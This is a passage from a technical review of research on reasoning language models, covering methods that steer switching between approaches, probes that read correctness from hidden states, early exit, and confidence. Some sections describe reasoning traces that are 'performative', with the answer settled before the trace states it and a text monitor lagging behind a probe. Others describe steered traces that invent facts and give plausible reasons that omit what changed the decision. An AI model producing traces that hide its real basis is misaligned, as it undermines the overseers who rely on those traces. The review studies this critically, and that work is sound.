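In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model to grade the abandoned thought. They first measured how underthinking varies with difficulty by counting the thoughts in each trace that were shorter than 100 tokens. On MATH-500, the count rose steadily with difficulty and was higher for problems the models got wrong. But harder problems also lead to more thoughts overall, so the count could rise even if the share of short thoughts stayed the same. A short thought also isn't necessarily promising, since a few sentences may be enough to show that an approach fails.

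SmartSwitch works as follows:

1. It watches the trace for cues such as "Alternatively".
2. At each cue, a process reward model, which is trained to grade individual steps of a solution, scores the thought that has just ended. If the thought is longer than 200 tokens, SmartSwitch splits it at paragraph breaks and uses the score of the last piece.
3. If the score is above 0.7, SmartSwitch deletes the switch and inserts a sentence telling the model that the idea is promising and worth exploring further. The model then continues from there.
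4. It does this at most three times per problem.

The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2024 without SmartSwitch and with three different thresholds.

| Model | Without | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 63.3 |
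| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 73.3 |

With SmartSwitch's threshold at 0.70, all five models improve, by 4.1 to 11.2 points. At 0.69 and 0.71, three of the five do worse than without SmartSwitch. Changing the threshold by 0.01 should affect few thoughts, and it is hard to see why a change in either direction would remove the benefit. The gains at 0.70 may therefore be largely luck.

It is also unclear how the scores were averaged. Zhang and colleagues say that each score is an average over 32 responses per problem. Such an average would rarely equal a whole number of solved problems out of 30, but all ten of their main AIME results with SmartSwitch do, which suggests that each result came from a single run.

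One experiment tested whether it matters which switches the method reverses. When the method intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 20.0% without intervention. It scored 36.7% when the chosen reward model picked the switches, but only 21.1 to 24.8% with three other reward models, one of them ten times as large. Reversing switches indiscriminately doesn't seem to help, but the evidence that a reward model can pick the right ones comes mostly from one reward model at one threshold.

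### Training a model to persist

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, object to methods that suppress all switches, including SEAL, whose vector also steers away from transition thoughts. A model that can't switch is stuck when its current approach is wrong. They instead train the model to persist at points where persisting is known to work.

They find switch points in two ways. Some paragraphs open with a phrase such as "another approach". At others, the entropy of the next-token probabilities is high on both sides of the paragraph break:

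H = −Σ p·log p

H is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one next token, and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which at least 80% of the detected breaks were real changes of approach.

For each thought, the model then receives only the question and that thought, and has to continue without words such as "wait", "but" or "alternatively". If it reaches the correct answer, this continuation becomes the preferred one and the thoughts that originally followed become the rejected one. The training minimizes

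loss = −log σ(β·(s_stay − s_switch) − γ)

Here s is a continuation's average log-probability per token, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the smallest model, β = 2 and γ = 1. If s_stay = −0.5 and s_switch = −0.4, the loss is about 1.46. If training moves s_stay to −0.3 and s_switch to −0.9, the loss falls to about 0.60.

These data also give a rough idea of how often persisting would have worked. The 1.5-billion-parameter model produced 16,177 thoughts on 1,051 competition problems, and 2,054 of those thoughts (13%) gave usable training pairs. The shares for the three larger models were similar. The test is strict because it removes the earlier context and bans even ordinary uses of "but", and the researchers dropped very long examples. When they had another model review a sample of the discarded thoughts, it judged about 8% potentially viable. Even counting these, only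 about one thought in five was worth continuing, so many of the switches were probably reasonable.

The table shows accuracy averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, and the tokens saved.

| Model | Unmodified | TIP | SEAL | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4 | 55.9 (1%) | 54.3 (21%) | 57.3 (30%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2 | 82.0 (1%) | 82.6 (9%) | 84.2 (34%) |
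| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7 | 80.9 (0%) | 80.8 (2%) | 82.0 (19%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9 | 84.9 (−1%) | 87.6 (10%) | 87.8 (20%) |

SteadyThought has the highest average for every model, but on the largest, SEAL comes within 0.2 points without training. Every run had a limit of 14,336 tokens. The unmodified models averaged 9,000 to 11,300 tokens on AIME, so the limit probably accounts for some of the gains. In the example Peng and colleagues print, the unmodified Qwen3-8B fails because it runs out of tokens.

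The training may teach brevity as well as persistence. The preferred continuation is usually much shorter than the rejected one, which may also be correct. Averaging the loss over tokens reduces the direct effect of length, but the model still learns from preferred examples that reach the answer sooner.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could still abandon a bad idea. They collected first thoughts that another model had judged wrong, and let the models continue from them. Training raised accuracy from 13.2% to 20.3% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% in Qwen3-8B, with about 30% fewer tokens. SteadyThought doesn't seem to trap models in wrong approaches. But the researchers did not run SEAL or TIP on this test, so it doesn't show that suppressing all switches would trap them.

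On three other test sets, covering commonsense, medicine and multistep stories, SEAL lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 72.8% to 35.5%, while TIP and SteadyThought raised it slightly. SEAL scored 24.8% on the medical questions, about what guessing among four options would give. This suggests that steering disrupted the answers more generally, so the drop may be only weak evidence against blanket suppression.

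### Steering by confidence

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, present ReBalance, which uses the model's confidence to decide whether to steer against frequent switching or against early commitment to a wrong path. They call the first overthinking and the second underthinking, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' usage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses underthinking for abnormally short or missing reasoning. For ReBalance, "hesitation" and "early commitment" are clearer terms.

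The method measures confidence for each paragraph-sized step. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the most likely token at each of its n positions, the confidence is their geometric mean:

c = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

For probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, c ≈ 0.71. ReBalance also computes the variance of c over the last two steps. Low confidence with high variance counts as hesitation, and high confidence with low variance as early commitment. From 500 MATH problems, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the first token of each kind of step and took the difference:

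v = (mean for hesitation) − (mean for early commitment)

scaled to length 1. During generation, they add αv at the first token of each step, with

α = sign(c − τ) · B · tanh|c − τ|

τ is a high confidence threshold and B a factor that depends on the model's current state. Below τ, α is negative and pushes the model to commit. Above τ, it is positive and pushes the model to explore.

The two pushes are very uneven. With τ = 0.95, a step with c = 0.65 gives tanh(0.30) ≈ 0.29, while complete confidence gives only tanh(0.05) ≈ 0.05 in the other direction. Unless B compensates, ReBalance mostly pushes towards commitment. Consistent with this, traces became shorter on every test set. The table shows percent accuracy and the tokens saved.

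| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.6 → 83.0 (23%) | 23.3 → 33.3 (14%) | 17.1 → 21.7 (21%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.8 → 92.6 (22%) | 46.7 → 53.3 (17%) | 33.8 → 39.4 (30%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.8 → 94.0 (19%) | 66.7 → 73.3 (13%) | 60.6 → 67.2 (22%) |
| QwQ-32B | 94.8 → 95.2 (19%) | 66.7 → 70.0 (28%) | 63.1 → 67.2 (15%) |

The AIME gains amount to one to three problems. The GPQA results are more interesting because Reflection Steering lost accuracy there while saving a similar share of tokens. With a fixed α, ReBalance's vector has the familiar trade-off between accuracy and length. A positive α raised accuracy on MATH-500 but lengthened traces, by 147% in QwQ-32B at α = 3, while a negative α saved tokens but lowered accuracy. Varying the strength therefore seems to help. A control that applied the same strengths at randomly chosen steps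 would test whether the benefit depends on matching the strength to the model's confidence.

The evidence for confidence as a signal is indirect. Li and colleagues found that longer traces have a lower minimum confidence (rank correlations of −0.62 to −0.80), but a trace with more steps has more chances to include a very uncertain one. Confidence also varies more in longer traces (correlations of 0.46 to 0.70). Neither result shows that a particular hesitation is wasteful. A model may be uncertain because it is about to abandon a good idea or because it has detected a mistake, and ReBalance treats both cases alike.

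*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) uses the position of the hidden state as its signal. It reports that efficient reasoning steps lie close together in one region, and that steps outside it tend to produce wordy text. Its method pulls hidden states back into the region during generation, which reportedly improves performance and saves tokens. A switch of approach that rescues a failing trace could also begin outside that region, and the method would then hinder it.

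### Steering towards progress

*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces state-conditioned progress-guided steering (SPS), which does not try to classify switches. Separate attempts at a problem often follow the same unsuccessful path, so SPS is meant to raise the chance that at least one of a few attempts is correct.

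They built the vectors from 200 mathematics problems. At paragraph breaks where the next token's entropy was in the top 20%, the model wrote 32 alternative next steps, and another language model judged whether each made progress. If z is the average hidden state of a step that made progress and m the mean for those from the same point that did not, the direction is

δ = z − m

Both groups share everything written so far, as with Nguyen and colleagues' vector for pruned models. The researchers then clustered similar hidden states into regions and stored several typical directions for each region. At each high-entropy paragraph break during generation, SPS finds the nearest region, picks one of its directions d at random, and adds αd throughout the next step. α is the percentile of the current entropy, which is between 0.8 and 1 at these breaks.

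The results for Qwen3-4B, in percent without and with SPS, include HMMT, another mathematics competition:

| Test set | Average of four attempts | At least one of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.8 → 76.7 | 76.7 → 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.3 → 70.0 | 70.0 → 83.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.5 → 48.3 | 53.3 → 66.7 |

The gains in the last column are three or four problems per set. SPS also raised average accuracy across six mathematics sets by 3.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 4.0 in Qwen3-14B. When the researchers stopped matching the direction to the current state, the chance of at least one correct answer fell by up to 5% in relative terms, more than when they removed any other component. The best direction therefore seems to depend on where the model is in the problem, whereas a single vector for or against switching stays the same throughout.

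SPS's calibration data could also help test when switching approaches leads to more correct answers. The 32 next steps from one point probably include some that continue the current approach and some that start a new one. If researchers had the model continue from each step to a final answer, they could compare the success rates of staying and switching from the same point, then check how well entropy, confidence or a reward model's score predicts which is higher.

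## Probes that read correctness and decisions from hidden states

A method that decides whether a model should stop, recheck or switch approach needs an estimate of whether the current answer is right. Probes can read this estimate from hidden states without the model generating extra text. Researchers have also trained probes to predict which answer or action a model will choose, sometimes before it generates any reasoning.

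### Judging intermediate answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. They prepared the data as follows:

1. They split each trace at its blank lines and started a new chunk at paragraphs with a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash looked for an intermediate answer in each chunk and compared it with the correct one.
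3. They merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk with one.
4. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk, and labeled it right or wrong.

The probe was a small two-layer network, though a linear probe often performed best in the search over settings. The table shows AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with training sets as rows and test sets as columns. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

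| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics do little better than chance on logic questions. The results in the AIME column are less certain because that test set has only 30 problems.

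A probe that decides when to stop should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |share right in bin b − mean prediction in bin b|

Bin b holds n_b of the N predictions. Suppose the probe rates half the answers at 0.9, of which 85% are right, and the other half at 0.6, of which 50% are right. The ECE is then 0.5·0.05 + 0.5·0.10 = 0.075. Zhang and colleagues report ECEs below 0.1 when training and test data come from the same dataset, although their table has values up to 0.14. On AIME, the probes trained on other datasets have ECEs of 0.25 to 0.31. This model gets about 77% of its intermediate answers right on MATH but only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH probably rates AIME answers too highly.

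The researchers also tested whether a probe can predict correctness before the answer appears. On MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. Always predicting "right" would be correct about 77% of the time, so the probe beat that baseline only at the end, and only slightly. Every chunk after the first follows an earlier answer. If these models mostly repeat a single answer, as the models in Cheng and colleagues' study do, the probe may often be predicting the correctness of an answer that is already in the text.

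To save tokens, Zhang and colleagues cut R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on MATH at the first answer that the probe rated above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the traces were 24% shorter and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. With a threshold of 0.9, they were 19% shorter with no loss of accuracy. At about the same token use, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.8. The researchers applied these rules to finished traces, so a working system would also have to find the intermediate answers as the model writes them.

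### When the final answer becomes readable

A model may settle on an answer long before its trace states one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call the reasoning that follows performative. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

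- A probe read the hidden states up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the trace there and made the model choose immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported the answer it indicated, or "N/A" if there was none.

These probes predict the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, probably because the choice is not readable at every token of a long trace. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state and predicts the answer from the weighted average.

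On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rises over a trace. For example, if the probe rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor from 0.40 to 0.95, their slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, and the difference is 0.40. For R1, the measured difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

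Model size has a similar effect. At the start of an MMLU trace, the probe's accuracy was near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and highest for the full R1. A larger model can recall more of the answers, so it needs less reasoning.

The gap is partly due to the monitor's instructions, which allow it to report only an answer that the trace indicates. A strong model allowed to guess could predict many of R1's MMLU answers by solving the questions itself. But forced answering shows directly that R1 could often have given its final answer at the start.

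An early answer can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favored the option that fits Python 2, with confidence reaching 90%, then switched to the correct option when the trace discussed the difference between the versions. On another question, about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

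Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these behaviors reflect genuine uncertainty. But a ratio of about two to one doesn't support the claim in their abstract that they occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The timing is also inconsistent. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this wasn't true in its GPQA traces, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come before the shift.

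Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of R1's accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. At that rate, a model that scores 90% would lose 2.7 percentage points.

### Stopping without trial answers

Other early-exit methods interrupt the trace to generate trial answers, which takes time. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these methods, DEER, cut the output of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K from 1,414 tokens to 960 but took 48% longer in total. The paper's own method uses hidden states to predict when to stop.

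SpecExit builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel. This speeds up generation without changing what the large model would write. SpecExit gives the draft model three extra outputs: confidence, progress through the necessary reasoning, and the number of tokens still needed.

The training labels come from trial answers. For each training trace, the researchers inserted the end-of-thinking marker after each successive paragraph until the model gave the same answer as after the full trace. They treated everything beyond that point as redundant, so progress reaches 1 there, whereas Eisenstadt and colleagues measured progress to the end of the trace. Because the labels depend on agreement with the model's original answer, the signals estimate whether further thinking would change the answer, not whether the answer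 is right.

During generation, SpecExit smooths the three signals over time and checks them at paragraph breaks. If the signals pass their thresholds, SpecExit inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its answer. The table compares SpecExit with EAGLE3, which uses speculative decoding without early exit.

| Model and test set | Accuracy | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
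| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GSM8K | 94.8 → 93.8 | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MATH-500 | 96.6 → 96.8 | 28% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME | 80.0 → 90.0 | 10% | −10% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 79.3 → 75.3 | 66% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 80.8 → 80.6 | 68% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA Diamond | 43.9 → 46.0 | 22% | 27% |

The paper's headline claim is 66% fewer tokens and a 2.5-fold speed-up without compromising accuracy. Those figures match the Llama model's results on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 4 points compared with EAGLE3. That drop is uncertain because EAGLE3 should not affect accuracy, yet the Llama model scored 59.2% with it and 49.9% without it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The Qwen model's time savings of 7 to 46% on easier sets are more typical of what a strong model would gain, and SpecExit was slower on AIME.

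### Does a probe only recognize easy questions?

A probe could predict correctness by recognizing hard questions, much as a teacher can often predict a wrong answer to a hard question without looking at the student's work. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The two answers usually belong to different questions, so a high AUROC does not rule out that the probe is only recognizing hard questions.

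Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question four times each. One probe reads only the question's difficulty, while another reads the quality of each attempt but happens to give higher scores on the hard question.

| Answers | Number | Difficulty probe | Attempt probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Easy question, wrong | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hard question, right | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
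| Hard question, wrong | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The four right and four wrong answers form 16 right-wrong pairs. The difficulty probe orders 9 of them correctly, ties on 6 and gets 1 wrong, for an AUROC of (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. The attempt probe orders 7 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.44. But on the six pairs that compare answers to the same question, the difficulty probe always ties and scores 0.5, while the attempt probe orders all six correctly and scores 1.

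Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison within questions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In each synthetic logic question, it had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin kept only attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

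On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the written tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and compared the probe with a baseline that also used facts about each question, such as its length and the number of proof steps.

| Predictor | All answers | Same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 | 0.52 |
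| Hidden states | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.734 | 0.69 |

Across all answers, the hidden states predict correctness no better than the baseline, so question difficulty could explain much of the original result. But difficulty can't explain why the probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question (95% interval 64 to 83%).

The probe may detect that the model is stating an answer early rather than that it has made a mistake. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer first 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. A classifier given only the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe within questions, at 75%, so the information is also in the text.

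Elsewhere, Kirin found no clear effect within questions. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs in another version of the model, and both intervals include 50%.

The same test would be useful for the probes of Zhang and colleagues. If their models mostly repeat one answer throughout a trace, then few traces contain both right and wrong answers, and nearly all the pairs of right and wrong answers used to compute AUROC come from different problems. Sampling several traces per problem would provide pairs from the same problem.

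### Tool calls readable before thinking begins

Language models that can call tools, such as a weather service or a search function, must decide whether a request needs one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this decision is readable before the model starts thinking. They used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two tests of when to call a tool, When2Call and BFCL.

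A linear probe on the hidden state just before the first thinking token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. The probe's accuracy fell early in the trace, then rose to nearly perfect by the end. The predictions before and after thinking agreed more than 80% of the time.

The researchers conclude that models can encode a decision before they deliberate. But the prompt contains the request and the available tools, and some BFCL requests fit none of the tools. A probe that detects whether a tool fits would also predict the call well, just as a correctness probe can detect an easy question. A classifier trained on the prompt text would show how much of the result this explains.

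To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with the difference of means between prompts that led to a tool call and those that did not. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision, out of 100 cases in each direction.

| Model and test | Call → no call | No call → call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
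| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

An unrelated vector for true versus false statements, with a similar activation norm, never reversed a decision, so the effect is specific to the direction. However, the steering strengths are very high. An α of 1 would move the average no-call state to the average call state, but the results in the table use α = 12, and α = 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. At the lowest strengths, 4 and 10, only 3 to 29% of decisions changed. If the model's decision depended mainly on its position along this direction, a much smaller α should have been enough.

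The researchers also added the vector throughout the prompt and response, so it could influence the model while it was thinking or writing the call. With thinking turned off, the strongest steering reversed only 18 to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions, which suggests some of the effect comes through the trace. Steering only at the last token of the prompt would better test whether a decision made before thinking lasts to the end.

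The traces often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it can't play music. With steering, it writes that the user may want the song played through this tool, and sets the volume to 100. In another case, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. With steering in the other direction, the model writes that the city may need a state, produces 2.87 times as much reasoning, and requests more details instead of searching.

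Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the changes into six categories. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the trace contained invented facts, parameter values or user wishes, and in the other 5 it mentioned a problem and then dismissed it. When steering stopped Qwen3-4B from calling a tool, the most common change was longer hesitation (18 of 27 cases).

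The judges knew which response was steered, and this could have influenced them. The task also forces some fabrication, since a model that calls a tool without the necessary information has to make up the missing values. Still, the examples show that a trace can contain plausible reasons for a decision but omit what changed it.

### Steering only when failure is likely

A probe that recognizes difficulty can still help decide which problems to steer. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its method, AdaRAS. Before Qwen3-1.7B answers, a small classifier reads activations from the prompt and predicts whether the model will fail. On AIME problems its AUROC is 0.835. AdaRAS steers only if the classifier predicts failure.

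AdaRAS steers individual neurons inside the MLPs. A neuron's activation is one of the weights in the sum that makes up an MLP's output. For each neuron, the researchers averaged the activation over right and wrong traces for the same problems and took the difference. They kept only neurons whose average has opposite signs in right and wrong traces. For example, a neuron that averages 0.3 in right traces and −0.2 in wrong ones qualifies, but one that averages 0.9 and 0.2 does not, even though its difference is larger. AdaRAS uses the 50 qualifying neurons with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the total, and adds a multiple of each difference to that neuron's activation at every token.

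Dong and colleagues found the neurons with 15 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and tested on the remaining 45. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

| Setting | AIME 2024 (of 23) | AIME 2025 (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| AdaRAS on every problem | 13 | 10 |
| AdaRAS on predicted failures | 14 | 12 |

The paper reports gains of over 13 points, which amount to three problems on each test. The classifier contributes one or two of those three. On a larger set of 150 AIME problems, AdaRAS raised the number solved from 71 to 79.

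These runs used greedy decoding, which also inflated SEAL's gains. When the researchers repeated the AIME tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the recommended sampling settings, AdaRAS added only about 1.1 points on each test, compared with 8.7 and 13.6 under greedy decoding. Without steering, the average of four sampled runs was again higher than the greedy score.

Vitenko's probe for useful checks had a similar AUROC, 0.84, but using it to control steering did not protect accuracy. The same AUROC is much more useful when the event being predicted is common. Vitenko's probe had to find events that occur at about 0.5% of paragraph breaks, whereas AdaRAS makes one prediction per problem, and on AIME the 1.7-billion-parameter model fails about half the time.

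### From reading to use

Steering along the direction that a correctness probe reads might make a model check its work better or answer correctly more often, if the model uses that direction. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights and a difference of means between successful and unsuccessful attempts, and none consistently raised the success rate. Dong and colleagues also used a probe's weights, to choose which neurons to steer. With this steering, the model solved one fewer problem on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025 than without steering.

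A probe's weights can be a poor steering direction even when the model uses the property. Suppose a hidden state is (s + n, n), where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n varies for unrelated reasons. The probe w = (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because (s + n) − n = s. The difference of means is (1, 0), since n has the same average in both groups. Adding w would also lower the second number by 1, although the probe uses that number only to cancel the noise and it has nothing to do with correctness. A failed attempt to steer with w therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use s.

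Early-exit results also leave open whether models use what they encode about correctness. Zhang and colleagues argue that their token savings show models don't, but the savings show only that an outside program can stop many traces early with little loss of accuracy. A model might use the same information when deciding whether to recheck and still check more than it needs to. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does little to discourage extra tokens.

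The clearest evidence that a model uses a readable signal of correctness comes from Lee and colleagues' CountDown model, which stopped accepting its own correct solutions when three of its attention heads were disabled. A comparable experiment on the general reasoning models would remove the probe's direction from the hidden state at the end of each intermediate answer and count the rechecks that follow. If the model relied on that direction to decide when to stop, removing it should make the model worse at distinguishing which answers need another check. Removing a random direction of the same size would show whether the disruption alone has that effect.

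## Experiments on confidence, hedging and abstention

A model might keep rechecking an answer until it is confident enough to stop. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea by asking models for their confidence after each proposed answer, building a steering vector from the replies, and checking whether that vector also changes backtracking. Other researchers have steered how models express doubt, or tried to make them decline questions that have no answer.

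### Repeated proposals of one answer

Cheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 traces from each of three 32-billion-parameter models. The questions came from AIME 2026, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics set OMEGA-500 and the general-knowledge set MMLU-Pro. A language model marked the answer proposals in each trace. On 60 traces the researchers labeled by hand, about nine in ten of its marks were correct, and it found 79% of the proposals in mathematics and 91% in multiple-choice questions.

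The table shows the share of traces by number of distinct answers, with the average number of proposals in parentheses.

| Model | One answer | Two answers | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 84.4% (8.6) | 11.7% (16.8) | 3.8% (26.6) |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% (6.0) | 8.0% (11.3) | 2.7% (23.5) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% (4.7) | 9.3% (11.2) | 3.1% (16.7) |

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the repetition. In traces with only one distinct answer, Qwen3 32B proposed that answer an average of 7.0 times on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 4.1 times on GPQA's graduate-level ones. The other two models show the same pattern.

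When the model continued reasoning after a proposal, its next token was a word like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" in 52 to 62% of cases. After the last proposal in a trace, the next token was one of these words less than 2% of the time. The researchers therefore use the probability of such a word as a quick measure of whether the model will backtrack.

### A direction from stated confidence

At the end of each proposal, Cheng and colleagues inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the model's probabilities for the next digit. The stated confidence is the average digit, weighted by probability:

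confidence = Σ d · p(d)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, its stated confidence is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7.

The researchers split the proposals at the median confidence and took 100 from each half. The confidence direction is the difference between the two groups' means, measured at the last token of the inserted words. Within each model, the directions from the five test sets have cosine similarities of at least 0.85. Asking for a number from 1 to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high", produced almost the same ranking of the proposals.

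Stated confidence alone weakly predicts when a model stops. Within a trace, its rank correlation with whether a proposal is the last one is 0.22. The maximum possible correlation is about 0.57, because most proposals are not the last.

### Confidence steers backtracking, but not the reverse

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues built a commitment direction by subtracting the mean hidden state at earlier proposals from the mean at final ones. They steered at a single token with α = 1 and α = −1. They measured α in units of the average hidden state's length, so both values are large changes to the hidden state. The table shows the difference between the results at the two values.

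| Model | Steering with | Backtracking probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.7 |
| | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.3 |
| | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.1 |
| | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changes the probability of backtracking about as much as the commitment direction does, but the commitment direction hardly changes stated confidence. Even when stated confidence started low, the commitment direction moved it by less than one point on average, so the asymmetry isn't explained by the many proposals that start near 9 and leave little room to steer upwards.

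The two directions are also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 in the layers around the best layer for the confidence direction. Perpendicular directions can still affect the same behavior. Suppose a hidden state is (x, y), stated confidence rises with x, and backtracking becomes less likely as x + y grows. Adding (1, 0) raises confidence and reduces backtracking, while adding (0, 1) reduces backtracking without changing confidence. Cheng and colleagues found this same asymmetry.

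In this interpretation, x would be an estimate of confidence that later layers use to select between checking and stopping, while y would be closer to the choice of the next word. The words each direction promotes are consistent with this. In Olmo, the confidence direction promotes "flawless" and "perfected", and its reverse promotes "questionable" and "controversial". The commitment direction promotes the beginning of the end-of-thinking marker, and its reverse promotes "However" and "But".

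Confidence tends to rise over a trace, so the high-confidence group contained later proposals on average. Matching the two groups by position removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. The researchers also built a third direction from proposals with a high and a low probability of a backtracking word. It steered backtracking better than either of the other two directions but moved stated confidence by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. The confidence direction therefore seems to capture more than the position in the trace or the next word.

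### Confident sentences compared with steering

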